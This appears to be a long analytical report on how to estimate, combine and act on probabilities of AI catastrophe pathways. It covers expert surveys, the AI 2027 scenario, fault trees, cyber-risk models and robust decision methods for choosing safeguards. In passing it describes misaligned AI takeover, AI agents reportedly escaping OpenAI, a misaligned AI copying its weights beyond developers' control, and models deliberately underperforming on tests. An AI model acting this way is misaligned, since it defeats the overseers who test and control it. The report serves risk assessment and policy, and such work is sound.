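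These results should raise estimates for several pathways, because a model that can break into a company's network could help a criminal, a government at war or a misaligned AI. They are the most direct evidence for misuse, since the models attacked when people told them to, and they don't show what the models would do unprompted. They also weaken any argument against takeover that relies on AI being unable to get into well-protected computers. They are much weaker evidence that an AI could control physical systems or survive without people, both of which were on RAND's list.

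### AI 2027 and its record

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario with dated events that people can check against what happens. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI agents are impressive but unreliable in 2025. AI then speeds up the company's research, and China steals one of OpenBrain's models in early 2027. By March 2027 OpenBrain has an AI that programs better than any human, and by September it has one that surpasses human AI researchers.

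OpenBrain then finds signs that its best system is misaligned, and the story splits into two endings. In one, the company races on, and AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the other, the company slows down and builds systems that are easier to monitor, which leaves a small group of people in charge of a superintelligence. The authors presented 2027 as a plausible date, though several expected these events to come later.

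Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, graded its predictions for 2025 early the following year in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. On the measures they could quantify, AI had progressed at about 65% of the predicted speed, while most of the descriptive predictions were on track. At that speed, the superhuman programmer that the scenario placed 23 months after publication, in March 2027, would take about 35 months and arrive around March 2028. This calculation assumes that the delay stays proportional, which is doubtful because in the scenario AI accelerates its own development.

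Before that, titotal had criticised the forecasting model behind the dates in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). The model tracks the length of task that AI can complete, and one version assumes that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, the next takes 4.5, then 4.05, and even infinitely many doublings take only 5 ÷ 0.1, or 50 months. This version therefore predicts that AI will handle tasks of any length within about four years, almost regardless of how capable it is at the start. titotal argued that neither theory nor past data gave enough support for such a curve. Even if the dates turn out to be roughly right, that would not show that the curve was correct.

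The early predictions are a weaker test of the ending. Suppose someone gives rapid AI progress a 30% chance, and thinks takeover has a 50% chance if progress is rapid and a 5% chance if it is slow. The overall chance of takeover is 18.5%. Now suppose the scenario's early predictions come true, and that this had an 80% chance of happening if progress was going to be rapid and a 40% chance if not. The chance of rapid progress rises to 46%, and the chance of takeover rises to about 26%. The increase in the chance of takeover comes entirely from the higher chance of rapid progress. The person has learned nothing about whether rapid progress leads to takeover, and still gives that a 50% chance.

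The two endings of *AI 2027* share the same history until late 2027, so even if every prediction up to that point came true, that would not favour extinction over survival. It would help to have evidence about the steps that separate the endings, such as whether developers can detect a misaligned system and whether they slow down when they do. People did discover the escape of OpenAI's agents in 2026, which is a little evidence about detection, but the system that OpenBrain has to catch in the scenario is far more capable.

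## How overlapping pathways can be combined in one estimate

Testing a scenario can make one pathway more or less credible, but a government may want to know the chance that AI causes a catastrophe by any pathway. That requires combining the separate estimates, and the result can depend heavily on how much the pathways overlap.

However much the pathways overlap, the chance of at least one catastrophe can't be lower than the chance of the most likely one, or higher than the sum of all the chances, capped at 100%. For the invented chances of 10%, 2% and 4% used earlier, the total lies between 10% and 16%. That range is precise enough for many purposes without studying the overlap.

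### Eighteen risks of at least 10%

These bounds are much less useful for the Delphi study. Saeri and colleagues' experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance each of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 under business as usual. The highest figure was 21.5%, for dangerous capabilities, and the 18 figures add up to at least 180%. The chance that at least one of the risks causes a catastrophe could therefore be anywhere from 21.5% to 100%.

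If 18 risks each had a probability of exactly 10% and were independent, the chance of avoiding them all would be 0.9¹⁸, or about 15%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. This isn't the panel's estimate. The experts rated each risk separately, and their ratings don't show how often the catastrophes would coincide. The categories also overlap. A single attack with an AI-designed virus could count under weapons, dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics, and the 85% calculation treats these as three separate chances of disaster.

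The sum of 180% is the expected number of risks that lead to a catastrophe, however the risks are correlated. If eighteen risks each have a 10% chance, then on average 1.8 of them lead to a catastrophe within five years, with a million deaths, 100 billion dollars of losses or something comparable. A reader who finds 1.8 too high can conclude that the experts overestimated the risks or counted the same events under several headings.

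Even the lower bound is somewhat uncertain. It holds for one person's beliefs or for the average of a fixed group, but a different group of experts rated each risk, so a total built from all their answers might not match the beliefs of anyone on the panel.

Assuming independence also makes safeguards look strangely ineffective. Even with pragmatic measures in place, the experts gave five risks more than a 10% chance and all 24 more than 5%. The combined chance that at least one occurs would then be 78% or more if the risks were independent, but the same answers allow a figure of about 12% if the risks overlap as much as possible.

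### What a common cause does to the total

Suppose people manage AI either badly or well, and nobody knows which. Each of 18 risks has a 10% chance overall. In either case, the risks are independent of each other.

| Common cause | Chance of a badly managed world | Each risk in that world | Each risk in a well-managed world | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 10% | 10% | 85% |
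| Weak | 50% | 18% | 2% | 64% |
| Moderate | 50% | 20% | 0% | 49% |
| Strong | 20% | 50% | 0% | 20% |
| Complete | 10% | 100% | 0% | 10% |

An expert who answered "10%" 18 times could hold any of these views. A common cause concentrates the catastrophes in the same worlds, as in the example of the careless world. This makes it more likely that several happen together, but less likely that at least one happens. In the "strong" row, a badly managed world has nine catastrophes on average. The expected number is 1.8 in every row, so a lower chance of at least one catastrophe means more catastrophes, on average, in the worlds where any occur.

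Racing between developers is an obvious candidate for a common cause because it can contribute to both misuse and takeover. But nobody has measured how strongly it links them, so the choice of row is a guess.

One pathway can also prevent another from occurring. Suppose misaligned AI has a 30% chance of wiping out humanity in the 2030s, and misuse has a 30% chance of doing so in the 2040s if anyone is left. The chance that misuse causes extinction is then 21% (30% of the remaining 70%), and the total risk is 51%. An expert asked how likely misuse is to cause extinction should answer 21%, which can be added to the 30% for misaligned AI. An expert asked how likely misuse is to cause extinction if humanity survives the 2030s should answer 30%, and adding that figure would wrongly give 60%. "The risk from misuse" could mean either probability, so a survey has to specify which.

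Toby Ord pointed out in his 2020 book *The Precipice* that removing one risk changes the value of removing another. If takeover has a 50% chance and misuse an independent 20% chance, the total risk is 60%. Removing the misuse risk lowers the total to 50%, a reduction of 10 percentage points. If the takeover risk is already gone, the same work lowers the total from 20% to zero. That reduction is 20 points because preventing misuse no longer leaves a 50% chance of catastrophe from takeover.

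This accounts for some disagreements about priorities. Suppose two people both give misuse a 10% chance, but the first gives takeover 90% and the second gives it 1%. Eliminating misuse would reduce the first person's total from 91% to 90%, and the second person's from 10.9% to 1%. The second person therefore has about ten times as much reason to work on misuse.

The calculation assumes that misuse and takeover are independent. Removing misuse alone would not lower the total if misuse caused a catastrophe only in worlds where a takeover also happened, but it would always lower the total by its full probability if the two never happened in the same world.

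### Averaging experts who disagree

When experts disagree, an analyst also has to choose how to average their estimates. Suppose one expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and another at 20%. The arithmetic mean is about 10%, while the geometric mean of odds gives a probability of about 1.6%. To calculate the latter, the analyst converts each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), which gives about 0.001 and 0.25. The analyst then multiplies the odds, takes the square root to get about 0.016, and converts that back to a probability.

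If one expert puts the risk at 0.1%, another puts it at 20%, and one of them is right but we have no idea which, then each figure has a 50% chance of being correct. The right combined estimate is the arithmetic mean, about 10%. A person deciding how much to spend on safety should normally use that number.

Defenders of the geometric mean reply that 0.1% is a strong opinion, and that the arithmetic mean barely reflects its strength. It takes about as much evidence to move someone from 1% to 0.1% as from 50% to 9%. Yet if the first expert had said 1%, the arithmetic mean would have been 10.5%, almost the same.

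The geometric mean of odds also gives the same answer whether an analyst accounts for new evidence before or after combining the estimates. Suppose both experts hear about an incident that is five times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Their estimates rise to about 0.5% and 56%, with an arithmetic mean of 28%. An analyst who averaged the original estimates and then accounted for the incident would get 36%. The geometric mean of odds gives 7.3% in either order. A defender of the arithmetic mean can answer that the incident is also evidence about the experts. The more worried expert had thought the incident more likely, so that expert's view deserves more weight afterwards, and with the right weights the arithmetic mean is 36% in either order.

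Very low answers can dominate a geometric mean. If the sceptic says one in a million instead of 0.1%, the geometric mean falls to 0.05%, while the arithmetic mean stays at 10%. A single answer of exactly zero makes the geometric mean zero, and seven people in the Persuasion Tournament gave that answer. By contrast, a few very high answers can pull the arithmetic mean far above what most people believe.

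The choice matters even more when experts disagree about pathways. In this invented example, takeover and misuse can't both happen:

| | Takeover | Misuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 20% | 0.1% | 20.1% |
| Expert B | 0.1% | 20% | 20.1% |
| Arithmetic mean | 10.05% | 10.05% | 20.1% |
| Geometric mean of odds for each pathway, then added | 1.6% | 1.6% | 3.1% |

Both experts put the total at 20.1%, but the figure in the last row is less than a sixth of that. Medians can cause the same kind of error. An analyst using either should work out each expert's total before averaging the totals.

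For a chain of steps, it is also right to multiply each expert's probabilities before averaging across experts. Suppose a takeover needs two steps, and one expert gives each step a 90% chance while another gives each 10%. Their totals are 81% and 1%, which average 41%. Averaging their estimates for each step first gives 50% per step, which multiplies to only 25%.

A disputed entry in a 2022 essay contest on AI risk shows how much can depend on these choices. Its author asked 42 people for probabilities for a chain much like Carlsmith's, and a simple calculation from their answers gave 18.7%. The author then simulated 5,000 respondents, drawing each answer from a randomly chosen real respondent. Combining the simulated totals by the geometric mean of odds gave 1.6%, which matches the two-expert example only by coincidence. About half of the simulated respondents had a total below 3%, because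 one very low answer makes the product small and high answers to the other questions cannot offset it.

One problem is that mixing different people's answers loses the correlations between them. In the two-step example, it would create imaginary people who answer 90% for one step and 10% for the other, and the average combined probability would fall from 41% to 25%. The essay also treats a spread of opinions as a spread of possible worlds, about half of them fairly safe. Even if that is correct, someone who doesn't know which world we are in should act on the arithmetic mean, which stayed close to the 15% that the contest's sponsor started from.

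The essay is more convincing about research priorities. If the risk is either very low or very high, learning which it is would be more useful than refining the average. One of the survey questions that best distinguished safe worlds from dangerous ones was whether people could stop a misaligned AI that had already acquired resources.

### Counting barriers instead of routes

Another way to estimate the total is to ask what would have to fail before any pathway could succeed. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways that humanity might survive AI over the next few thousand years:

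- In a technical plateau, scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- With alignment, extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- With oversight, people reliably detect and disable any AI that has such destructive goals.

Destruction in this model includes extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. It doesn't include AI taking political control while leaving people free in their personal lives. Humanity is destroyed only if all four barriers fail, so the model multiplies four chances of failure, each on the assumption that the earlier barriers have failed. Cappelen and colleagues work out the result for several imaginary people:

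| Imaginary person | Technical plateau works | Cultural plateau works | Alignment works | Oversight works | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

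The optimist and the pessimist differ by a factor of nine on the chance that each barrier fails, and so by a factor of 9⁴, or 6,561, on the chance of destruction. The paper mistakenly applies that ratio to the chance of survival, which differs only by a factor of about three (99.99% against 34.4%). The paper also describes a hesitant pessimist who gives each barrier between a 5% and a 25% chance of working. That implies a chance of destruction between about 32% and 81%, but the paper puts the lower end at 24%.

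Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance still has to be 75% confident in alignment or oversight to put the risk below 5%. Optimists may find that confidence reasonable, so the conclusion depends on how serious the problems with alignment and oversight are.

Cappelen and colleagues' main worry about oversight is that small risks accumulate over thousands of years. An independent 0.1% risk each year adds up to 63% over a thousand years. But if better safety methods halved the annual risk every decade, the total would never get much above 2%. They answer that AI will keep developing new abilities that existing safety methods can't handle, so dangerous periods will keep returning.

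Because the model counts barriers, it can't count one attack three times under different headings. But its result doesn't show which pathway would cause the catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues deliberately leave aside how AI would destroy humanity, whether by military weapons, an engineered virus or gradual economic disempowerment. Their barriers also need careful definitions to cover misuse. Many people would call an AI aligned if it obeyed its owner, but that kind of alignment would not stop a terrorist who owned one from misusing it.

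Strengthening one barrier can weaken another. In one of the paper's examples, a safety system stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody tries to ban further research, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the safety system and destroys humanity. Conditional probabilities can represent this kind of link, but only if the person estimating them has thought of it.

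### Fault trees and probability bands

A fault tree can show both the conditions a catastrophe requires and the different ways they could be met. In Barrett and Baum's tree for takeover by a superintelligence, AND joins the six main conditions because all of them must hold, but OR joins many of the branches underneath because any one of them is enough. For example, people could create a self-improving AI from a new design, by copying a human brain, or in some other way. AND also joins the steps in copying a brain, which are scanning it, translating the scan into a digital model and running the model.

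Barrett and Baum wrote "AND/OR?" in some places because they did not know which applied. For example, some safety measures are taken before an AI starts to improve itself and others while it does so, and it is unclear whether a disaster requires both sets to fail or only one. If each set has an independent 40% chance of failing, the chance of disaster is 16% if both must fail (AND) and 64% if one failure is enough (OR). An analyst who thinks AND and OR are equally likely can average the two results to get 40%, but that average hides a basic uncertainty about how the system works.

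Barrett and Baum also attach possible safeguards to the branches. For example, boards that review risky research might prevent some dangerous projects and require others to use containment, so they appear in more than one part of the tree. The paper assigns no probabilities and covers only this pathway. To combine it with misuse and war, someone would have to draw similar trees for those and mark every cause that appears in more than one tree. Treating each appearance of a race as a separate event would repeat the false assumption of independence that produced the 85%.

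Engineers normally fill in a fault tree with the failure rates of components. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* explains why that is so difficult for AI systems. Engineers can measure or model how often a power grid's generators, lines and transformers fail, but nobody can divide a modern AI system into parts like these, and the system may develop new ways to fail as it pursues its objectives. Assessors using the paper's framework therefore place each risk in a broad band of probability and severity, and write down their evidence and assumptions. A workbook then combines the results into a report card for the AI system.

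Broad bands avoid false precision, but combining them increases the uncertainty. Suppose ten pathways each have between a 0.1% and a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. If nobody knows how they overlap, the total chance could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, a hundredfold range compared with a tenfold range for each pathway.

### From a hacking test to a damage estimate

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, go further and put numbers on whole scenarios. Their method has six steps:

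1. Choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack. Cyberattacks gave 560 combinations, which the team cut to a small set.
2. Break each scenario down into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each stage and the damage from a successful attack.
3. Estimate these quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI, mainly from past incidents.
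4. Choose measurements of AI ability, which so far means scores on standard tests.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI that could solve test tasks up to a certain difficulty.
6. Combine the answers in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probabilities for each event depend on the events and conditions that lead to it.

Small changes in the quantities can produce a large change in their product. Suppose 100 groups each attempt five attacks a year, 2% of the attacks succeed, and each success does 1 million dollars of damage. The expected damage is 10 million dollars a year. If AI raises these figures to 120 groups, six attempts each, a 3% success rate and 1.2 million dollars per success, the expected damage rises to about 26 million dollars a year, although no figure rises by more than half.

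The network can also represent common causes. For example, an attacker's skill affects every stage of an attack, so multiplying the average chances of success at each stage would give too low an answer, as in the two-step example. Murray and colleagues can avoid this error by adding skill to the network as a shared parent of all the stages. Each run of their simulation takes all its values from one expert, rather than mixing different people's answers as the 2022 essay did.

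For simplicity, the models leave out some links, such as the likelihood that a higher chance of success should attract more attackers. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI triples both the number of attacks and their chance of success, and a 50% chance that it changes neither. Each doubles on average, so treating them as unrelated would multiply the expected damage by four. The correct multiplier is five, the average of nine (if both triple) and one (if neither changes).

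*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine types of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. In seven of them, the AI available in October 2025 raised the expected annual damage. No single factor was mainly responsible, since AI increased the number of attacks in some risk models and made attacks more likely to succeed or more damaging in others.

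The size of the increase is much less certain. Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for only one of the models, which covered ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. For the rest, the team used an AI model to simulate five experts. On the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but some of their other figures, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. When these figures were multiplied together, the humans' estimate of the increase in damage could be more than ten times the simulated one. The humans also made some odd judgements. For example, one estimated that a quantity would fall to a third of its starting value with AI, apparently without having noticed what that value was.

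AI appeared to reduce the expected damage from elite espionage and from ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts' answers suggested that current AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. Their ranges were also narrower than those in the estimates without AI, which removed some of the worst outcomes and lowered the average, so part of the apparent benefit comes from the method. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. AI has also become much better at hacking since then, as the Zero Energy tests show.

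Expected damage is easier to combine than probability because it can be added up even when failures coincide, unless one failure makes another worse. The power grid and the hospitals are an example. But the nine models cover only a sample of possible attacks, so their sum would probably be too low, and the method does not produce a figure for total risk. The chance that losses in one year exceed a catastrophic threshold is even harder to estimate, because it depends on whether many attacks succeed together.

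### What the models cannot yet do

Jackson and colleagues brought together 22 experts to discuss such methods and published their conclusions in 2026. They found that most current models assume that their quantities are independent, usually without a good reason. For example, an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Checking every pair of quantities for links soon becomes impractical as the number of quantities grows. Five quantities form 10 pairs, but the 24 risks in the Delphi study would form 276.

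Assuming independence when events share common causes makes an estimate too low if every stage of an attack has to succeed, and too high if any one of several pathways is enough. If a model includes both cases, its overall estimate could be too high or too low, and its users may not be able to tell which.

An ordinary Bayesian network also can't contain loops. An arms race might make war more likely, and fear of war might intensify the race. Modellers can work around this by giving each year its own set of events, so that this year's race affects next year's risk of war, but each added year needs more estimates. The probability tables also grow quickly. An event that depends on ten yes-or-no conditions needs 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination. Most existing models avoid these problems by describing a single moment, in which defenders do not respond to attackers.

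The models also leave out many scenarios. Murray and colleagues' network, for example, could include an allowance for unlisted routes, but they set it to zero to simplify the calculation. Workshop participants suggested that current estimates may be lower bounds, which can help people compare safeguards but can't show that a system is safe. Coverage is worst where there are no past cases to learn from, as with loss of control. Comparing a detailed model of cyberattacks with a sketchy model of takeover is therefore risky, since takeover may look less dangerous only because its model omits more.

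Researchers can test parts of a model of AI catastrophe, but they can't check the whole model against past catastrophes the way insurers check flood models against past floods. To test one part, they could measure how much access to an AI improves novice hackers' performance and compare the result with the model's prediction. Such experiments can't show whether the whole chain of events would lead to catastrophe. They also miss errors shared by every model. If AI systems deliberately perform badly in tests, or testers don't try hard enough to bring out their abilities, every estimate based on test scores will be too low. Using AI to simulate experts raises a similar concern, because an AI is then helping to judge how dangerous AI is.

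Combining pathways is hard because the existing models have few terms or measures in common. Cybersecurity has a standard list of the steps in an attack, but there is no equivalent for biological weapons, manipulation or loss of control. The cyber models measure harm in dollars, which would be a poor measure of extinction or lasting dictatorship. Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method works for risks that build up through cascading effects over time, such as labour market disruption, so it probably can't handle gradual disempowerment.

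Most participants in the workshop expected to need several models with different assumptions rather than one grand model. Weather forecasters combine models too, and give more weight to those that have predicted well. Models of AI catastrophe have no such record, so any weights would be a matter of judgement. Different models may still lead to the same conclusions about safeguards even when their estimates of damage are far apart, and Jackson and colleagues think this agreement may matter more for decisions than an accurate total. The agreement is much less reassuring if the models all have the same gap. For example, if they all leave out gradual disempowerment, they will all give preventing it no value.

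## How a decision can be sound while the ranking is disputed

People can agree on a safeguard while disagreeing about which danger makes it necessary. Suppose two experts divide the total risk of an AI catastrophe among three pathways that never overlap:

| | Misaligned takeover | Misuse | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 70% | 15% | 15% |
| Expert 2 | 15% | 70% | 15% |

A funder can afford one of three measures, which all cost the same. Measure A halves the risk from takeover, B halves the risk from misuse, and C cuts all three risks by 30%. If the total risk is 100 points, each measure removes this much of it:

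| Measure | According to Expert 1 | According to Expert 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35 | 7.5 | 21.25 |
| B | 7.5 | 35 | 21.25 |
| C | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Neither expert would choose C first. But by each expert's own estimates, C is only 5 points worse than their favourite, while the other expert's favourite is 27.5 points worse. C is also the best on average, and it is the best choice for anyone who gives Expert 1 between an 18% and an 82% chance of being right.

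C wins partly because A removes only half of the takeover risk. If A removed 90%, it would remove 63 points according to Expert 1 and 13.5 according to Expert 2, for an average of 38.25 compared with C's 30. A funder should then choose A if Expert 1 has more than a one-in-three chance of being right. If both experts are equally likely to be right, A is better than C once it removes more than about 71% of the takeover risk. Expert 2 would still consider A the worst of the three, so a choice can be sound for an undecided funder even if one of the experts objects to it.

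### Regret and robust decision making

The 5 and 27.5 points are what decision theorists call regret, the difference between a strategy's result and the best result available in the same future:

Regret(strategy, future) = best performance of any strategy in that future − performance of this strategy in that future

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed choosing the strategy whose largest regret is smallest. By that rule, C is the better choice in the first version of the example, where its largest regret is 5 and A's is 27.5. When A removes 90% of the takeover risk, A is the better choice, because its largest regret is 21.5 and C's is 33. If A removes between 71% and 76% of that risk, A is better on average but C's largest regret is smaller.

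Savage himself described problems with the rule. It doesn't depend on how many people hold a view, so if 99 experts agreed with Expert 1 and one agreed with Expert 2, it would still choose C over the original version of A. People can also manipulate the result by lying about their beliefs, and a very unlikely disaster can dominate the choice.

In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) developed a less rigid method called robust decision making. They designed it for deep uncertainty, where the people involved don't know or can't agree on how the system works, how likely the outcomes are, or how to value them. Researchers disagree about all three for AI catastrophe.

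An analyst using the method first runs a computer program to generate hundreds to millions of scenarios, each combining a possible future with a strategy. The analyst looks for a strategy with small regret across many futures and many people's values, then searches for futures in which it does badly. The analyst can then improve the strategy and search again, or tell decision-makers that choosing it means betting that those futures will not happen. If the analysis uses probabilities, Lempert and colleagues recommend asking how different the probabilities would have to be to change the conclusion. For the choice between C and the original A, confidence in Expert 1 would have to rise from 50% to 82%.

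They tried the method on sustainable development in the twenty-first century and found that no fixed strategy was robust. They therefore favour adaptive strategies, such as launching a product in one town and expanding only if it sells. An adaptive AI law might let companies train stronger models until outside testers found a specified dangerous ability, and then require a delay.

The method works badly if the analyst considers too few pathways. Suppose a third expert puts 70% of the risk on gradual disempowerment, which C does not affect, and 30% on the original three pathways. By this expert's estimates, C removes only 9 percentage points of the total risk, while a measure that halved the risk of gradual disempowerment would remove 35. C looked robust only because the first two experts had both left out gradual disempowerment.

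The experts may also disagree about the total risk. Suppose Expert 1 puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and Expert 2 puts it at 1%. These are the reductions in percentage points, with A again halving the takeover risk:

| Measure | According to Expert 1 | According to Expert 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 0.075 | 3.54 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.35 | 0.93 |
| C | 6 | 0.3 | 3.15 |

A is now best on average, although neither expert has changed their ranking of the pathways. Its largest regret is also smaller than C's. Lempert and colleagues describe an alternative, relative regret, which divides the regret by the best available result. C's relative regret is 14% for both experts, while A's is 79% for Expert 2, so C is again best by that measure. Relative regret may help two parties reach a compromise that both find fair. But a funder who wants to prevent as many deaths as possible should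 normally use the absolute figures, so they can't ignore the dispute about the total.

### When research could change the choice

Before choosing a measure, the funder could pay for a study of which expert is right. In the original example, with each expert equally likely to be right, the funder would choose C without the study and remove 30 points. If the study showed for certain which expert was right, the funder would choose that expert's favourite measure and remove 35. Perfect information is therefore worth 5 points.

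Real studies can be wrong. If a study that is right 80% of the time supported Expert 1, A's expected reduction would be 29.5 points, still less than C's. The funder would choose C whatever the study found, so the study would be worth nothing for this decision, even though it moved the funder's confidence in the expert it supported from 50% to 80%. A study that is right 90% of the time would be worth 2.25 points.

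The same 80% study becomes useful if A removes 90% of the takeover risk. The funder would choose A without the study, but would switch to C if the study supported Expert 2. The chance of that switch makes the study worth about 3.3 points on average.

Research on the measures can also help without settling the experts' dispute. Suppose A is equally likely to remove 50% or 90% of the takeover risk. On average, A would remove slightly less risk than C, so the funder would choose C. Learning how well A works before choosing would be worth about 4 points, because the funder would switch to A if it turned out to remove 90%.

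A study is also more likely to influence a decision if both sides agree beforehand on what they will do with the result. Lempert and colleagues give the example of an environmental assessment before a construction project, which may win the most support if everyone believes the project will depend on its findings. Researchers who disagree about AI could likewise specify which result would lead them to fund A and which would lead them to fund B. But they would need a question whose answer would shift their views more than the questions in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, where the answer to even one of the best would hardly have narrowed the gap between the two sides.

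### Ranked lists and linked remedies

An agency may still want a ranked list, especially if it has to explain its priorities to the public. *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)* (Florig, Morgan and colleagues, 2001) describes a careful way to make one. Specialists define the risks, decide which attributes matter and describe each risk on a standard summary sheet. Groups of ordinary people or officials then use the sheets to rank the risks in a structured exercise. For AI, the attributes might include the number of deaths, whether society could recover and how strong the evidence is.

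In *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)*, Morgan, DeKay and colleagues (2001) tested their method by having 218 risk managers rank 22 health and safety risks at an invented middle school. The managers ranked the risks in two ways, by judging each risk as a whole and by weighing its attributes. The two approaches gave reasonably similar rankings, and so did different people and groups, even when they disagreed about how much each attribute mattered. There was less agreement about a set of high-variance risks. AI catastrophes would probably be harder to rank than the school's risks, because specialists would disagree about what to write on the sheets summarizing each risk. Deliberation would be more useful for questions of value, such as whether a lasting dictatorship is worse than a pandemic that kills 40 million people.

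Even an accurate ranking of risks can be a poor guide to spending. ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, advises organisations to rank risks by likelihood and impact and to allocate effort in proportion to expected harm, according to Saeri and colleagues. That could put most of the money into a risk that nobody knows how to reduce. Ranking the remedies by how much risk each would remove avoids this problem. But Cox (2009) points out in *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?* that if the benefits of the remedies are uncertain and correlated, funding them from the top of the list until the money runs out does not generally remove the most risk.

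Suppose three research projects could each prevent the same takeover. Two rely on the same technique for reading an AI's thoughts, which has a 50% chance of working. The third uses a different technique, which has an independent 40% chance. A funder who could afford two projects and chose those with the highest individual chances would pick the two that share a technique, for a 50% chance of success. Replacing one of them with the third project would raise the chance to 70%.

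The best single measure may not belong in the best pair. In the original example, C has the smallest maximum regret if the funder can afford only one measure. If the funder can afford two, and each removes its usual share of the risk the other leaves, A and B together have a maximum regret of 12 points, compared with about 19 for either pair that includes C. A funder who went by the average would still include C, because pairing it with A or B removes slightly more risk on average than pairing A with B.

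Cox recommends choosing remedies as a portfolio, much as investors choose shares that won't all fall at once. Doing this precisely requires knowing how strongly the remedies' outcomes are correlated, which nobody has measured for AI. Without those figures, a funder can still avoid spending everything on projects that would fail for the same reason.

### Four measures that affect several pathways

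Measure C was an invention, and no real safeguard cuts every risk by the same amount. Some safeguards do affect several pathways at once, though, and four of them show how the benefits and drawbacks differ:

| Measure | Pathways it could make less likely | Pathways it could make more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Misaligned takeover, misuse | Concentration of power, if only big companies can afford to comply |
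| Security of model weights | Misuse, misaligned takeover, AI-worsened war | Concentration of power, if a few companies control the only strong models |
| Pandemic surveillance | Misuse or takeover that relies on a virus | Concentration of power, if a government uses health data to monitor its critics |
| Slower development | Misaligned takeover, misuse, gradual disempowerment | Concentration of power, if the leaders keep their lead; war, if a hostile state overtakes them |

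All four measures could make concentration of power worse. Someone who ranks that pathway first may therefore object to the whole list, and a government that adopts all four should look for a way to offset this side effect.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that every leading AI company give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. The evaluators would report incidents and check training processes as well as finished models. Checking training matters because OpenAI's agents escaped before any release. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes a reply in which Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, promised that his company would give evaluators this access.

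Such evaluators could find both a model's hidden tendency to deceive and its ability to help terrorists, so people who disagree about which is worse can still support them. They would do much less about gradual disempowerment, since a model can pass every safety test and still replace millions of workers.

Who can act on the results also matters. In late September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The experts on Saeri and colleagues' panel thought that AI users and the public were most vulnerable to the risks, while developers and governments were most responsible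 for addressing them. That is a reason to want more than self-policing, because a company that bears only part of the harm has too little incentive to act on a bad test result. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body that would test models across the industry, which *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) discusses.

**Security of model weights.** In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei also calls for security standards to protect the weights of advanced models. A criminal who stole them could remove the safeguards, a hostile government could use them militarily, and a misaligned AI could copy them to computers its developers don't control. Better security also makes it safer to slow down AI development, as Christiano argues. But it doesn't help with models whose weights are already public, or with harm done by a model's rightful owner.

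In Scientific American, Vermeer recommends better pandemic surveillance, fewer nuclear weapons and limits on the most powerful greenhouse gases to lower the risk of extinction, whether from AI or another cause. An early warning is useful whether a virus comes from nature, a terrorist or an AI, so people can support surveillance without agreeing on whether misuse or takeover is more likely. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience doesn't require that agreement either. However, pandemic surveillance does nothing against a cyberattack or a coup.

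**Slower development.** Of the four measures, a slowdown could affect the most pathways, and it is the most disputed. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development. The signatories wanted society to have the option to slow down, but they did not ask it to do so immediately. Competitive pressure makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone.

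Amodei went further in September and called for slower progress now. He worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like those that escaped from OpenAI might be able to take over computers across the whole internet. He thinks an extra year or two of research on today's models could greatly reduce the risk, whereas a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangerous behaviour of later ones. This is an argument about takeover, but a delay would also give governments more time to prepare for misuse and job losses.

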